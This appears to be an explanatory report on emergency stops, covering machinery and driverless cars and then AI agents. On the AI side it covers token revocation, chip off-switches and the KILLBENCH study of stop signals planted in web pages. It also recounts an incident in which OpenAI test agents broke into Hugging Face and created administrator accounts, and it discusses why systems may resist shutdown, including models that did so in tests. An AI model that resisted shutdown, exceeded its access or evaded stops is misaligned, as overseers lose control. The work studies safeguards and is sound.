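These figures are for a level floor. On a 5% downward slope, gravity reduces the deceleration by about half a metre per second squared, and the stopping distance grows to roughly 1.2 metres. A heavy load or a wet floor can lengthen it further, and braking harder might topple the boxes. The European Union requires self-propelled machinery to slow and stop safely under all the loads, speeds, surfaces and gradients its maker allows. The designer should measure the stopping distance under the worst permitted combination of these conditions.

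### Stopping by radio

A wire from the button to a mobile robot is impractical, so a remote stop button has to work by radio. If the robot stopped only when it received a stop message, a lost connection would disable the button without anyone noticing. Designers avoid this with a keep-alive signal. The button unit might send a message every tenth of a second to confirm that the robot may run. Pressing the button changes the message to a stop command. The robot also stops if no valid message arrives for half a second.

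At 1.5 metres per second, the robot travels another 0.75 metres in that half second before it reacts to the lost signal, which raises the stopping distance from 1.0 to nearly 1.8 metres. A shorter wait would reduce this distance but cause more needless stops, because warehouse racks and busy wireless networks often interrupt the signal briefly. After enough needless stops, staff may look for a way to disable the function. The delay doesn't affect the scanner, which is on the robot and works without the link. Anything that has to protect people within a metre or two therefore belongs on the robot, and the radio stop can deal with slower problems.

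The Machinery Regulation requires remote-controlled machinery to stop automatically and immediately when the driver loses control, when it receives a stop signal, when it detects a fault in a safety-related part, or when no validation signal arrives within a specified time. The machinery must also respond only to signals from its intended control units.

A red stop button on a tablet or handset looks the same whether or not the device is connected, so in an emergency a person may lose time pressing one that doesn't work. Under ISO 13850, designers should prevent confusion between active and inactive buttons, for example by lighting only the active ones. The standard also requires at least one button that is permanently available at the machine.

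### Machines that fall when the power goes

When the power to the warehouse robot's arm is cut, gravity still pulls on the arm and the box. Most industrial arms have spring-loaded brakes that close when the current stops. The brakes take a moment to grip, and a part in free fall drops about 5 centimetres in 0.1 seconds and 20 centimetres in 0.2 seconds. Gears and friction usually reduce the drop, but it still matters to someone whose hand is underneath.

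The gripper needs a separate design to keep it from dropping its load when an emergency stop cuts the power. A suction gripper lets go of a box when the pump stops, unless a valve traps the vacuum long enough for somebody to remove the box. A gripper that a spring closes and a motor opens keeps its grip without power. The European Union requires that no moving part, and nothing the machine is holding, fall when the power or the communication link fails.

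Brakes can also hold an arm against the person it has trapped. Rescuers then need a way to release the brakes or move the arm by hand, preferably without restoring power to a robot that has just malfunctioned.

Drones are harder to stop because one that loses power at a height of 50 metres hits the ground in about three seconds at more than 110 kilometres per hour, ignoring air resistance. When a drone loses its signal, it usually hovers, lands or flies back to its starting point, all of which require power. European rules also require drones in class C5, which may operate in some populated areas, to have a separate system for ending the flight. This system must be independent of the automatic flight controls, force the drone down and soften the impact, for example with a parachute. Forcing a drone down makes sense when it is about to leave an area that the operator has cleared of people,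 because a crash inside that area is better than an uncontrolled flight beyond it.

#### Spot, a robot with two ways to stop

Spot, a four-legged inspection robot made by the American company Boston Dynamics, has a software stop based on a keep-alive signal (described in *E-Stop Service*). The user registers one or more devices, such as the tablet that controls the robot, and each must keep sending check-in messages. If a device misses a deadline, or sends a message that doesn't permit operation, Spot turns off its motor power (described in *Robot Services*).

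A device can trigger either of two stops. CUT removes motor power at once, and the robot drops. SETTLE_THEN_CUT makes the robot try to halt and sit down before the power goes off. These correspond roughly to stop categories 0 and 1. Boston Dynamics encourages programmers to use the gentler stop where possible, but the red button in its sample program, explained in *Creating an E-Stop endpoint*, cuts power immediately. So does the physical button at the rear of the robot, according to DroneDeploy's *E-Stop*.

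This is a reasonable division. A programmer can plan for the robot to sit when its battery is weak or it loses its connection. But a person may hit a red button because the robot is moving wrongly, and the software that would make it sit may be at fault. Spot doesn't have far to fall on flat ground, but on a staircase it could tumble onto somebody below, so users should keep people off the stairs beneath it.

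Spot's owner also has more freedom than a buyer might expect. Up to version 3.2 of the software, the motors would not start unless the stop service was running, but from version 3.3 the robot can operate without it. Another function, covered in Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service*, lets programmers set timers and choose what happens when each expires. The robot can record an event, return automatically, make a controlled stop, or immediately shut down its motors and computers. Automatic return might suit a robot inspecting an empty tunnel, which could walk back until it regains its signal, but in a corridor full of people it would keep the robot moving after its operator had lost the ability to stop it. Anyone assessing such a robot needs to check how the owner has configured it and test what it does when the link fails.

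#### Humanoid robots

A humanoid robot stays upright by constantly adjusting its joints. If a 1.7-metre robot topples like a rigid pole, its head hits the floor at about 7 metres per second (25 kilometres per hour). A robot whose joints go limp would crumple and probably land more slowly, but it could still seriously injure a person beside it.

A category 1 stop can let the robot kneel or sit before the power goes off. This requires working balance software, a clear patch of floor and perhaps a second or two. A robot that has already lost its balance may have none of these. A designer can add a timer that cuts the power if the robot hasn't settled, and a scanner that keeps people at least the robot's height away. Replacing the legs with a wide, wheeled base removes most of the problem, but the robot can then no longer climb stairs or cross rough ground.

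Existing standards are a poor fit for robots that need active control to keep their balance. ISO 10218 was originally written for arms on a fixed base, and ISO 3691-4 covers trucks that stay upright when their motors stop. In 2025, ISO had a working draft of a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that balance actively, whether on legs or wheels. Until a standard is finished, a maker has to justify the stop through its own risk assessment, including the risk that the robot will fall. A certificate showing that the button cuts power reliably would not cover that risk.

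### Driverless cars and the Cruise crash

A driverless car cannot always stop safely where it is. SAE International, the engineering body that defines the levels of driving automation, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable, stopped state that a vehicle should reach when it cannot or should not continue its trip. The car might stop on the hard shoulder, in a parking space, or in its lane if it can go no further. If the car is designed to drive with nobody ready to take over, its software has to choose the place and drive there.

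On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then treated the crash as a side impact and began to pull over to get out of traffic, with the woman underneath. The car dragged her about 6 metres, at up to roughly 12 kilometres per hour, before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries.

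Cruise's lawyers commissioned the engineering firm Exponent to analyse the crash. Exponent found that the software had failed to track the woman accurately and had misidentified where the car had struck her. It concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The department alleged that Cruise had at first shown it video only up to the initial stop, which Cruise disputed. In November Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay still after certain collisions.

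Pulling over is the right response when a self-driving car's sensor fails on an empty road, because a car that blocks the lane may cause a crash or delay an ambulance. After a collision with something the car cannot identify, moving may be more dangerous than staying still. Designers could let the software pull over after a fault but, after a collision, require a person to inspect the scene, in person or through cameras, before the car moves. A remote operator would need to see the ground around and beneath the car.

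The same problem affects any machine that makes a protective movement after stopping. An arm that backs away to free a worker's trapped hand may crush the other hand. The Machinery Regulation normally requires a deliberate human action to restart a machine, but it lets machines in automatic mode restart by themselves if this creates no hazard. To rely on that exception, a maker would have to show that the machine can detect the relevant hazards after a stop, including a person standing where its sensors work poorly.

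### What European law requires from January 2027

The Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive. It doesn't cover cars, which have separate European Union rules, or most household appliances. It covers drones only for risks that aviation law doesn't already cover. Machines that reached the European market lawfully under the old directive before that date can still be sold.

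The regulation requires most machines in its scope to have an emergency stop that is clearly visible and quick to reach. Its terms are much the same as those of the ISO standard. When a machine has several control panels, only one may control it at a time, but the stop buttons on all of them must keep working.

The regulation's general section on stopping does not apply to a machine's travel. For the warehouse robot, the section covers the arm, while separate requirements on braking and obstacle detection cover the wheels. An autonomous mobile machine must work inside a protected enclosure or carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles, and it may need both.

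If an autonomous machine has a supervisory function, the regulation allows a remote supervisor to use it only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. Those commands must work only while the supervisor can see the working area, directly or indirectly, and the machine's protective devices are operational. If the supervisory function is inactive, the machine must not be able to operate. The machine must also carry out its own safety functions whatever the supervisor orders, so a mistaken command should not drive it into somebody.

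Machines that learn face further restrictions. Neither the machine nor its operators may change the settings of a safety function if the change could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A robot that learns to deliver more boxes by passing closer to people must therefore be unable to shorten the distance at which its scanner stops it. If software makes safety decisions in such a machine, it must be possible to record data on those decisions and keep the data for a year. If machine learning performs the safety function and its behaviour can evolve, the maker must also go through a stricter conformity procedure with an outside assessment body.

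The European Union changed the rules on AI in machinery when it amended its AI Act in July 2026. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems, which include a means of stopping them, no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. The amendment did not change the January 2027 date.

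Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* argues that this creates a gap of about two years. In its example, a forklift's AI fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind some boxes, so the emergency brake never engages, and the forklift keeps no record of the cause. The Machinery Regulation would still require the maker to prevent such hazards, and it already has rules for safety functions that evolve through machine learning. But the forklift could easily use a detector that was trained once and then left unchanged. Such a detector may not count as self-evolving, in which case the rules on recording its decisions and on outside assessment may not apply. Buyers can close much of the gap by requiring the records and an independent test in the purchase contract.

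Manufacturers have asked for more time. CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026) asked the Commission to postpone the cybersecurity requirements to December 2027, in line with the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, so that companies would not have to do compliance work twice. The July amendment did not grant the postponement. The requirements affect remote stops because they oblige makers to protect safety software against tampering and to design control systems that withstand foreseeable attacks. A maker launching a robot in early 2027 should plan to show that an intruder on the network cannot block the stop command or loosen the limits that trigger it.

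## Stopping an AI model or software agent

An emergency stop on a robot cuts power to the motors. A software agent has no motors, but people can interrupt the program that carries out its model's requests, and they can do so at several points. When an agent pays a company's invoices, each payment goes through four steps:

1. The program sends the model the invoice, its instructions and the results of earlier steps.
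2. The model outputs a request, such as "pay £400 to supplier 118". No money has moved yet.
3. The program checks whether the agent has permission to make this kind of payment. If so, it passes the request to the bank, along with a digital pass that proves the program may use the account.
4. The bank makes the payment and returns a confirmation, which the program includes in its next message to the model.

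Removing the permission stops the payment at step 3, and cancelling the pass makes the bank refuse it at step 4. Closing the program ends the whole cycle. Cutting off the model leaves the program with no new requests to carry out. Broader stops act on the computers that run the software.

### Seven places to apply a stop

The times below are typical ones, counted from the moment somebody decides to act.

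| Where the stop acts | Who holds it | How fast it works | What it may leave running | What else it interrupts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tool or permission | Deployer | At the next action | The agent's other tools | Very little |
| The agent's accounts and credentials | Deployer, and the services that issued them | At once, or after an hour or more | The agent itself, and any credentials nobody knew about | People and programs that share the account |
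| The program that runs the agent | Deployer, or the firm hosting the program | Seconds | Scheduled tasks and other agents it has started | Work in progress |
| The developer's service | Developer | Minutes for one customer, perhaps hours for a whole model | The program, which may switch to another model | The customer's other uses of the model, or every customer's |
| The cloud account | Cloud provider | Minutes | Copies at other providers or on private machines | The customer's other systems on that account |
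| The data centre's power | Data centre operator | Minutes, if backup power goes off too | Copies in other buildings | Everyone else's work in the building |
| The chips | Nobody yet | Hours to days in the most detailed proposal | Older chips without the feature | Everything else on the chip |

Removing one permission works well when the operator knows which tool is causing the harm. If an agent starts issuing wrong refunds, the operator can revoke its access to payments and let it keep answering customers' questions. The program or the bank has to enforce the change. If the operator only tells the model in its instructions not to pay anyone, the model may still output a payment request, and the program will carry it out.

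Closing the program stops the agent, but the operator still has to cancel any tasks it has scheduled and close any other agents it has launched. The control that closes the program should be on a separate machine, under an account the agent cannot use. Otherwise, an agent that can run code might be able to disable the control.

The developer can refuse to run the model for one customer or for everyone. Perez cites a news report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take down Claude Fable 5, one of the two models in the June dispute. But the customer's program keeps running after the model is stopped, and some companies configure their programs to switch to another supplier's model when the usual one is unavailable. This is a sensible precaution against outages, but in an emergency it could let the harmful task continue with a different model, so the deployer should be able to turn off the automatic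 switching.

A cloud provider can stop any program or AI model that a customer runs on the computers it rents out. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates this method as ready to use now, since providers already suspend accounts routinely. However, a customer can move to a provider in another country or divide the work among several providers, and no provider can suspend machines that the customer owns.

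Cutting the mains supply to a building doesn't stop its servers, because batteries and diesel generators take over. The operator has to disconnect those as well and make sure the servers don't resume the same work when the power returns. Disconnecting the affected servers from the network is often better. The agent can then no longer reach a bank or anyone else's computer, other customers keep their service, and investigators can still examine the servers' memory.

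### Why a revoked login may still work

When a program logs in to a service, it usually receives an access token, a digital pass with an expiry time, and sends it with every request. Many services check only that the token is genuine and has not expired. They don't check with the login system whether the login has been revoked, because that would slow down every request. Revoking the login therefore prevents the program from getting a new token, but its current token keeps working until it expires.

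Suppose an agent takes 20 actions a second and its tokens are valid for an hour. If the operator revokes the login just after the agent receives a new token, the agent can take up to 20 × 3,600 = 72,000 more actions before the token expires. With one-minute tokens, the maximum is 20 × 60 = 1,200. Revocation comes, on average, halfway through a token's life, so the typical figures are about 36,000 and 600.

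Short-lived tokens work like a keep-alive signal and have the same drawback. If tokens last one minute, a login system that fails for a few minutes stops every agent that depends on it, including those working properly. A company can avoid some of these stoppages by setting different rules for different actions. The bank could check with the login system before every payment and accept the delay, while an hour-long token does little harm if the agent is only reading a public web page.

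An agent that can create accounts or issue its own tokens may keep its access after the operator revokes its original login. The operator then has to find the extra accounts and replace the cryptographic keys that make the tokens valid.

### Switches inside the chips

All the stops above require a deployer, developer or building owner to cooperate. A switch inside the chip could, in principle, stop an AI system whose owner refuses to cooperate or one running on smuggled chips in an unknown location.

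Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives a detailed design. Each AI chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block would control some simple operation that the chip cannot do without, such as addition or the routing of data, and would permit it only with recent authorisation:

1. When the chip is switched on, the block's usage allowance is zero, so the operation it controls doesn't work.
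2. The block generates a random number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever has the power to authorise use.
3. If the authoriser approves, it uses a secret key to sign a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
5. Every operation uses up one unit. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts the operation it controls.

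An owner cannot reuse an old licence, because the block generates a new number each time. Taking the chip apart doesn't let the owner forge a licence either, because the chip contains only a public key, which can check a signature but cannot create one.

The large number of blocks is meant to defeat physical tampering, because an attacker would have to disable most of them on every chip without damaging the circuits beside them. Petrie estimates that a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so even 10,000 blocks would use only about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an Nvidia H100 AI chip.

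Nobody can reliably send an "off" message to a shielded chip in an unknown place, so Petrie makes the chip stop when licences stop arriving. This makes the switch slow. He suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken network link doesn't halt legitimate work. The authoriser could refuse new licences immediately, but the chips would run until they had used up their allowance. The allowance counts operations, not hours, so a chip that sat idle with its power on would keep whatever it had left. The switch could end a months-long project on stolen chips, but it would be of little use against an agent in the middle of an attack.

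The secret keys would also become a target. Anyone who stole them could issue unlimited licences, and destroying every copy would permanently disable the chips. Petrie proposes keeping backups in several places and requiring several independent parties to sign each licence. His design does not settle the political dispute over who those parties should be.

Ansari assessed 20 hardware measures for governing AI and classed embedded off-switches as technically plausible but without a working prototype. Nvidia's H100 chip already has some of the components. It has keys fused into it during manufacture, runs only firmware (the chip's built-in control software) that carries a valid signature, and can prove to another computer what it is running. It also has counters that record how many operations it performs, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults. Owners can reach the counters through the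 firmware, so they would be unreliable if an owner was determined to cheat.

Ansari describes a less drastic scheme that would reduce a chip to 1% of its performance when its licence expired. Intel has used similar technology to sell processors with features that customers pay to unlock. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) also favours slowing chips down, on the grounds that a complete halt disrupts other work on the same system and that many threats don't require one. But a slowed chip can still do damage. At 1% of its normal speed, the agent in the token example would act every five seconds, which is fast enough to empty a bank account.

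Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such controls, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work began at the end of 2026, the switch would become useful between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Plans for an emergency before then have to rely on the other six places in the table.

### Stopping somebody else's agent

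The owner of a website under attack by an agent usually has none of those switches. The owner can block the agent's connection, but the agent may return from another address. Agents sometimes treat text on a web page as an instruction, and attackers already exploit this to redirect them. Lee and colleagues tested whether a website could use the same weakness to stop an agent by putting a message on the page.

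Their test, KILLBENCH, gives web-browsing agents 550 harmful tasks, such as collecting people's personal details or looking for weaknesses in a website. The tasks run on copies of websites built for research. The second page each agent visits contains a stop signal. A halt counts as a success only if the agent gives up as soon as it meets the signal, before doing anything harmful. The researchers also ran 250 harmless tasks with the same signals, because a signal that stops every agent would make a website useless to customers who shop through agents.

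Researchers compared four signals: a direct command to stop, a legal warning that cites computer-misuse laws, a text that an automated search selected for its effect on several models, and a character string that another program optimised to make a model refuse.

| Signal | Harmful tasks halted (average across models and types of agent) | Harmless tasks still completed (GPT-5.2 only) |
|---|---|---|
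| None | Not applicable | 78.7% |
| Text chosen by automated search | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| Direct command | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| Legal warning | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| Optimised characters | 3.7% | 48.4% |

The halt rates exclude tasks that the agent refused before it saw any signal. The highest rate was 98.1%, for the automatically chosen text and an agent that ran on xAI's Grok 4.3 and could also process images. Rates varied widely between models. Across all four signals, agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 halted in 46.2% of cases, while those based on Google's Gemma 4 halted in 8.9%.

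Signals worked much less well when the operator had prepared the agent to ignore them. With Grok 4.3, the automatically chosen text halted 31.1% of all harmful tasks, down from 71.3% without that preparation. Lee and colleagues also tested a model that other people had modified to stop it refusing harmful requests. It ignored the legal warning almost every time, but the two strongest signals still halted it in more than a third of cases. The researchers think this is because the modification stopped the model from refusing harmful users but not from following instructions on a page.

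Rates on real websites will probably be lower, because the test made sure that every agent saw the signal, whereas a real agent may skip the page or read only part of it. The researchers ran each combination once and tested only agents that browse the web. A more basic problem is that developers are trying to make agents ignore instructions planted in web pages, because criminals use the same technique to steal data. These signals will become less effective as developers succeed.

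The effect on harmless agents rules out putting such a signal on every page. Lee and colleagues suggest limiting it to pages where an agent could do the most damage, such as those for changing account settings or exporting large amounts of data. There it could be an extra layer of protection that takes little effort to add, but the site still needs to be able to close accounts and block connections.

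### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, Hugging Face had to stop another company's agents without relying on them to obey. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July and grew out of OpenAI's tests of its agents' hacking ability. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's monitoring software, which uses an AI model to separate real threats from routine warnings, connected several signals and flagged the intrusion. Hugging Face closed the weaknesses that had let the attacker in, removed the attacker's access, rebuilt the affected machines, and revoked the stolen credentials. OpenAI (2026) also credits Hugging Face's security team and software agents with detecting and stopping the activity there.

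Hugging Face needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events to find out what had happened. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Any organisation that expects to investigate an AI attack should choose and test such a model beforehand.

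When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, it didn't know which model was behind it. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the incident had affected its data. OpenAI's August technical report describes how the company found the answer. On 19 July its security software flagged unusual activity in its research systems, which at first seemed unrelated to the break-in. On 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had collected. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its response, and that it had found the address of an OpenAI computer in its investigation.

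Tracing the source therefore took four days from the announcement and a week from the end of the intrusion. In the meantime, Hugging Face's measures protected only Hugging Face. On 19 July, agents in OpenAI's tests were still gaining unauthorised control of OpenAI's own machines.

Once OpenAI discovered the problem, it used several of the stops in the table. On 20 July it blocked the test from running and cut off outbound network access for the research workloads involved. It also removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, because revoking the agents' original logins might not have disabled them. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down every job involving the family of research models chiefly responsible and had locked away the weights. On 25 July the company stopped all remaining training and use of the main model and others derived from it. Although OpenAI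 had full control of its models, it took until 29 July, nine days after the discovery, to find and shut down the last version from the same family, which had been running with little traffic.

OpenAI could have acted much earlier. On 27 June its monitoring detected agents scanning the research network, and responders linked this to the same kind of test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had caused an outage, OpenAI took the compromised service offline and revoked the agents' credentials, but it resumed the hacking tests two days later. According to the report, incident managers did not realise at the time how significant the agents' communication with each other was. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

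Faster switches would have made little difference. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes a campaign of about 17,600 recovered actions over roughly four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds. At that rate, a token that stayed valid for an hour would have allowed about 160 more actions. The campaign went on for days while the people who could stop the agents didn't know they should, and the company that had noticed the harm didn't know whom to call.

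### Weights that anyone can copy

OpenAI could eventually lock away its research model because the weights had stayed on its own computers. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up this option. Anybody can download them and run the model without an internet connection, and the developer has no list of the copies and no way to send them a command. Changing the licence may deter a law-abiding company but not a criminal.

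People also alter the models they download. The modified model in KILLBENCH was a version of Qwen3.5, a model whose weights were published by its developer, Alibaba. Lee and colleagues chose it because it was the most popular modified version on Hugging Face. If a developer builds a stop into published weights, somebody can remove it and share the altered model.

The hardware a model needs limits who can run it, but some models can run on a home computer. The version of Gemma 4 in KILLBENCH has about 31 billion weights. Weights are commonly compressed to half a byte each, which reduces this model to about 16 gigabytes, small enough for the memory of a high-end gaming graphics card. The largest published models need several specialised chips, so many copies of them probably run in data centres, where a cloud provider can still suspend the account running them.

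Publishing the weights therefore removes the developer's service from the seven places in the table where a model can be stopped. The deployer of each copy can still close the program running it, and the police can seize the computer if they can find it. But nobody can stop all the copies at once. A model stolen from its developer presents the same problem, except that the developer may not know the copies exist.

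*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* discusses two possible technical remedies: models that run only on particular hardware, and models that nobody can retrain for dangerous purposes. It reports that neither has even a functional prototype, but it sees no technological obstacle to limiting which models developers publish. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) asks how capable a model would have to be for its open release to make a worldwide off-switch infeasible. Somebody has to answer that question before the release, because the release cannot be reversed. Limiting publication also has a drawback. Hugging Face was able to analyse the July attack quickly only because a capable model with published weights was available.

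### Can AI be switched off?

The Indian Express lists several obstacles to a kill switch: there are many data centres with backup systems, hackers could take over the switch, and building one into chips could take years.

Backup equipment in data centres is less of an obstacle to stopping a model than it looks, because it protects against accidents and the operator who installed it can also turn it off. A developer that keeps its weights private has to know which servers run the model to direct customers' requests to them, so it can instruct those servers to stop running the model without cutting any power. Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June shows that a developer can do this for every customer. OpenAI's overlooked version suggests that developers may keep poorer track of research copies than of the ones they sell.

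The worry about hackers is justified, because a control that halts a model everywhere would let an intruder cut off every hospital and business that relies on it. A developer can require two people to approve such a stop, while letting a single employee pause one suspicious agent. Chips take years to redesign, but that is an objection only to the chip-level switch.

Knowing which data centres run the leading models is enough to stop a particular company's model, but not to find one agent among millions of ordinary programs. Ansari notes that large AI facilities are hard to hide because they use so much power, and that infrared images can reveal their heat. But electricity use alone doesn't distinguish AI from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. In one study that Ansari cites, software identified AI training with 95% accuracy from data such as power use and network traffic.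 Nobody has systematically tested such software against people who disguise their work, and a harmful agent on a few rented servers would be far less conspicuous than a training run.

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that favours preparing for a worldwide halt, list four kinds of emergency measure for a system that has escaped its operator's control:

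- Investigators could trace the system to the machines it runs on, for example through its internet address. The list warns that this might be very difficult or effectively impossible.
- Governments and companies could limit its spread. Cloud providers, banks and online job platforms could check that their customers are real people, and software makers could repair weaknesses before the system exploited them.
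- As a last resort, authorities could shut down the hardware. MIRI's researchers don't know whether this is feasible for a system that has spread beyond data centres to large numbers of personal computers. The methods they suggest studying include switching off parts of the electricity grid and using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics over a wide area.
- Operators of stock markets, power grids and supply chains could install circuit breakers, which stop a failure in one part from spreading to the rest.

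Blacking out a region to stop one program could easily kill more people than the program would, because hospitals, water pumps and telephones also need electricity. The blackout would also fail if copies of the program were running elsewhere. No AI system is known to have spread across the world's personal computers in this way, so these methods are for a danger that may never arise. Checking customers and repairing weaknesses would be worth doing anyway, since both also hinder human criminals.

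Unlike every other stop described here, circuit breakers work even if nobody has identified the system responsible. An exchange can suspend trading after a sudden fall in prices without knowing whose program caused it.

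## Designing a system that accepts being switched off

The stops described so far act on a system from outside. They become less reliable if the system can interfere with them, and an agent that runs code and sends messages may have many opportunities to do so. Researchers have therefore tried to design systems that leave their off switch alone.

Some systems do not need to be designed to accept being switched off. MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, almost certainly has no information about the people who could shut it down and no way to hinder them. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) uses it as an example of a system whose shutdown depends only on what people want. The difficulty arises when a system can both take the switch into account and affect it.

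### Why a goal can be a reason to avoid a stop

The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes his remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody will switch the robot off on the way. Disabling the switch raises its chance of delivering the coffee from 90% to 100%, so a program that selects the action most likely to succeed will disable the switch first, even if nobody programmed it to preserve itself.

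A system can also have an incentive to switch itself off. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) considers an agent that scores nothing after a shutdown. The agent does better by preventing the shutdown if it expects to gain points by continuing, and by switching itself off if it expects to lose them. "Expects" and "prefers" describe what a system calculates or reliably selects. Whether a machine could have an interest in continuing is a separate question.

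Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the coffee example doesn't show that every system will resist being switched off. A system may have several goals, and if one of them is to respect people's wishes, disabling the switch would help it get the coffee but violate that goal. Anyone making the argument must also explain why a system would resist when carrying on would cause a catastrophe, since a catastrophe would ruin most goals too. Thorstad is right about what the example fails to show, but a designer needs some assurance that a particular system won't resist, and his objections don't provide it.

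In tests, some leading models have resisted being shut down, but the scenarios were artificial and no real-world rate is known.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether a machine could have a reason to keep its off switch working. It describes a game between a human and a robot whose goal is to benefit her, but which is unsure what she wants. The robot can act immediately without consulting her, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

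Suppose the robot calculates a 90% chance that an action is worth +10 to the human and a 10% chance that it is worth −20. Switching off is worth 0. The other two choices compare as follows:

- Acting at once: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7
- Waiting for a human who always judges correctly: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

Waiting is worth 2 more because the human blocks the action when it would do harm. The robot does better by leaving the switch alone, even though it is fairly confident the action is good.

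Real people make mistakes. If the human errs with probability e, she permits a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. Waiting is then worth:

0.9 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.1 × e × (−20) = 9 − 11e

Waiting is worth more than 7 only if e is below 2/11, or about 0.18. The robot should therefore wait for somebody who is wrong one time in ten, when waiting is worth 7.9, but not for somebody who is wrong one time in four, when it is worth 6.25.

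The acceptable error rate depends heavily on the robot's confidence. The table uses the same payoffs and varies only the probability that the action is good.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting for a human who never errs | Waiting pays if the human errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 10 | Never pays |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% of the time |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% of the time |
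| 60% | −2 (switching itself off, at 0, is better) | 6 | 43% of the time |

A robot that is certain about what a human wants gains nothing by deferring to her judgement, and does worse whenever she makes a mistake. Sometimes it is right for the robot not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. But a robot that is certain and wrong has the same incentive to ignore the switch.

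The kind of error the human makes also affects the robot's incentive. If a manager approves every payment without reading it, waiting is worth 7, the same as acting at once, so the robot has no reason to keep her involved. In this model, giving the supervisor enough time and information to judge well therefore also strengthens the robot's incentive to leave the switch alone.

These results depend on the robot having the right goal. A robot that maximises its own score regardless of what the human wants gains nothing from her judgement. The game also covers only a single decision, in which the human is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

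Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible about what people want, because it then can't select useful actions to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows when the robot has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also describes a fine balance between a robot too certain to defer and one too uncertain to be useful.

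*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) describes a robot that estimates a human's preferences from what she tells it. When her judgement is imperfect, the robot leaves the off switch alone only if it takes account of its own uncertainty. A model that produces a single best guess, with no measure of how wrong it might be, does not meet this condition.

The usual way of collecting preferences may add to the problem. Developers often show people two answers from a model and make them pick the better one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows that people who have to choose between answers they cannot rank may choose differently the next time, so the system may infer that they are irrational. A system that overestimates human error has less incentive to defer to people. Letting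 people answer "I can't compare these" would give the system more accurate data.

### Training that ignores interruptions

Even a robot with no information about its off switch can learn to avoid situations in which people switch it off. This can happen in reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system tries actions and gradually favours those that bring higher numerical rewards.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it receives nothing. Outdoor work therefore brings an average reward of 0.5, ignoring the time each job takes, and the robot learns to stay indoors. The owner wanted to protect the robot from the rain but also taught it to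 avoid the more important job.

Orseau and Armstrong want the robot to learn as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. In their scheme, an interruption temporarily replaces the robot's choice of action, for example with "stand still", and leaves its observations and rewards alone. Whether the robot then learns to avoid interruptions depends on how it calculates the value of an action. Two common methods do this differently:

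- Q-learning: reward now + γ × value of the best next action
- Sarsa: reward now + γ × value of the next action actually taken

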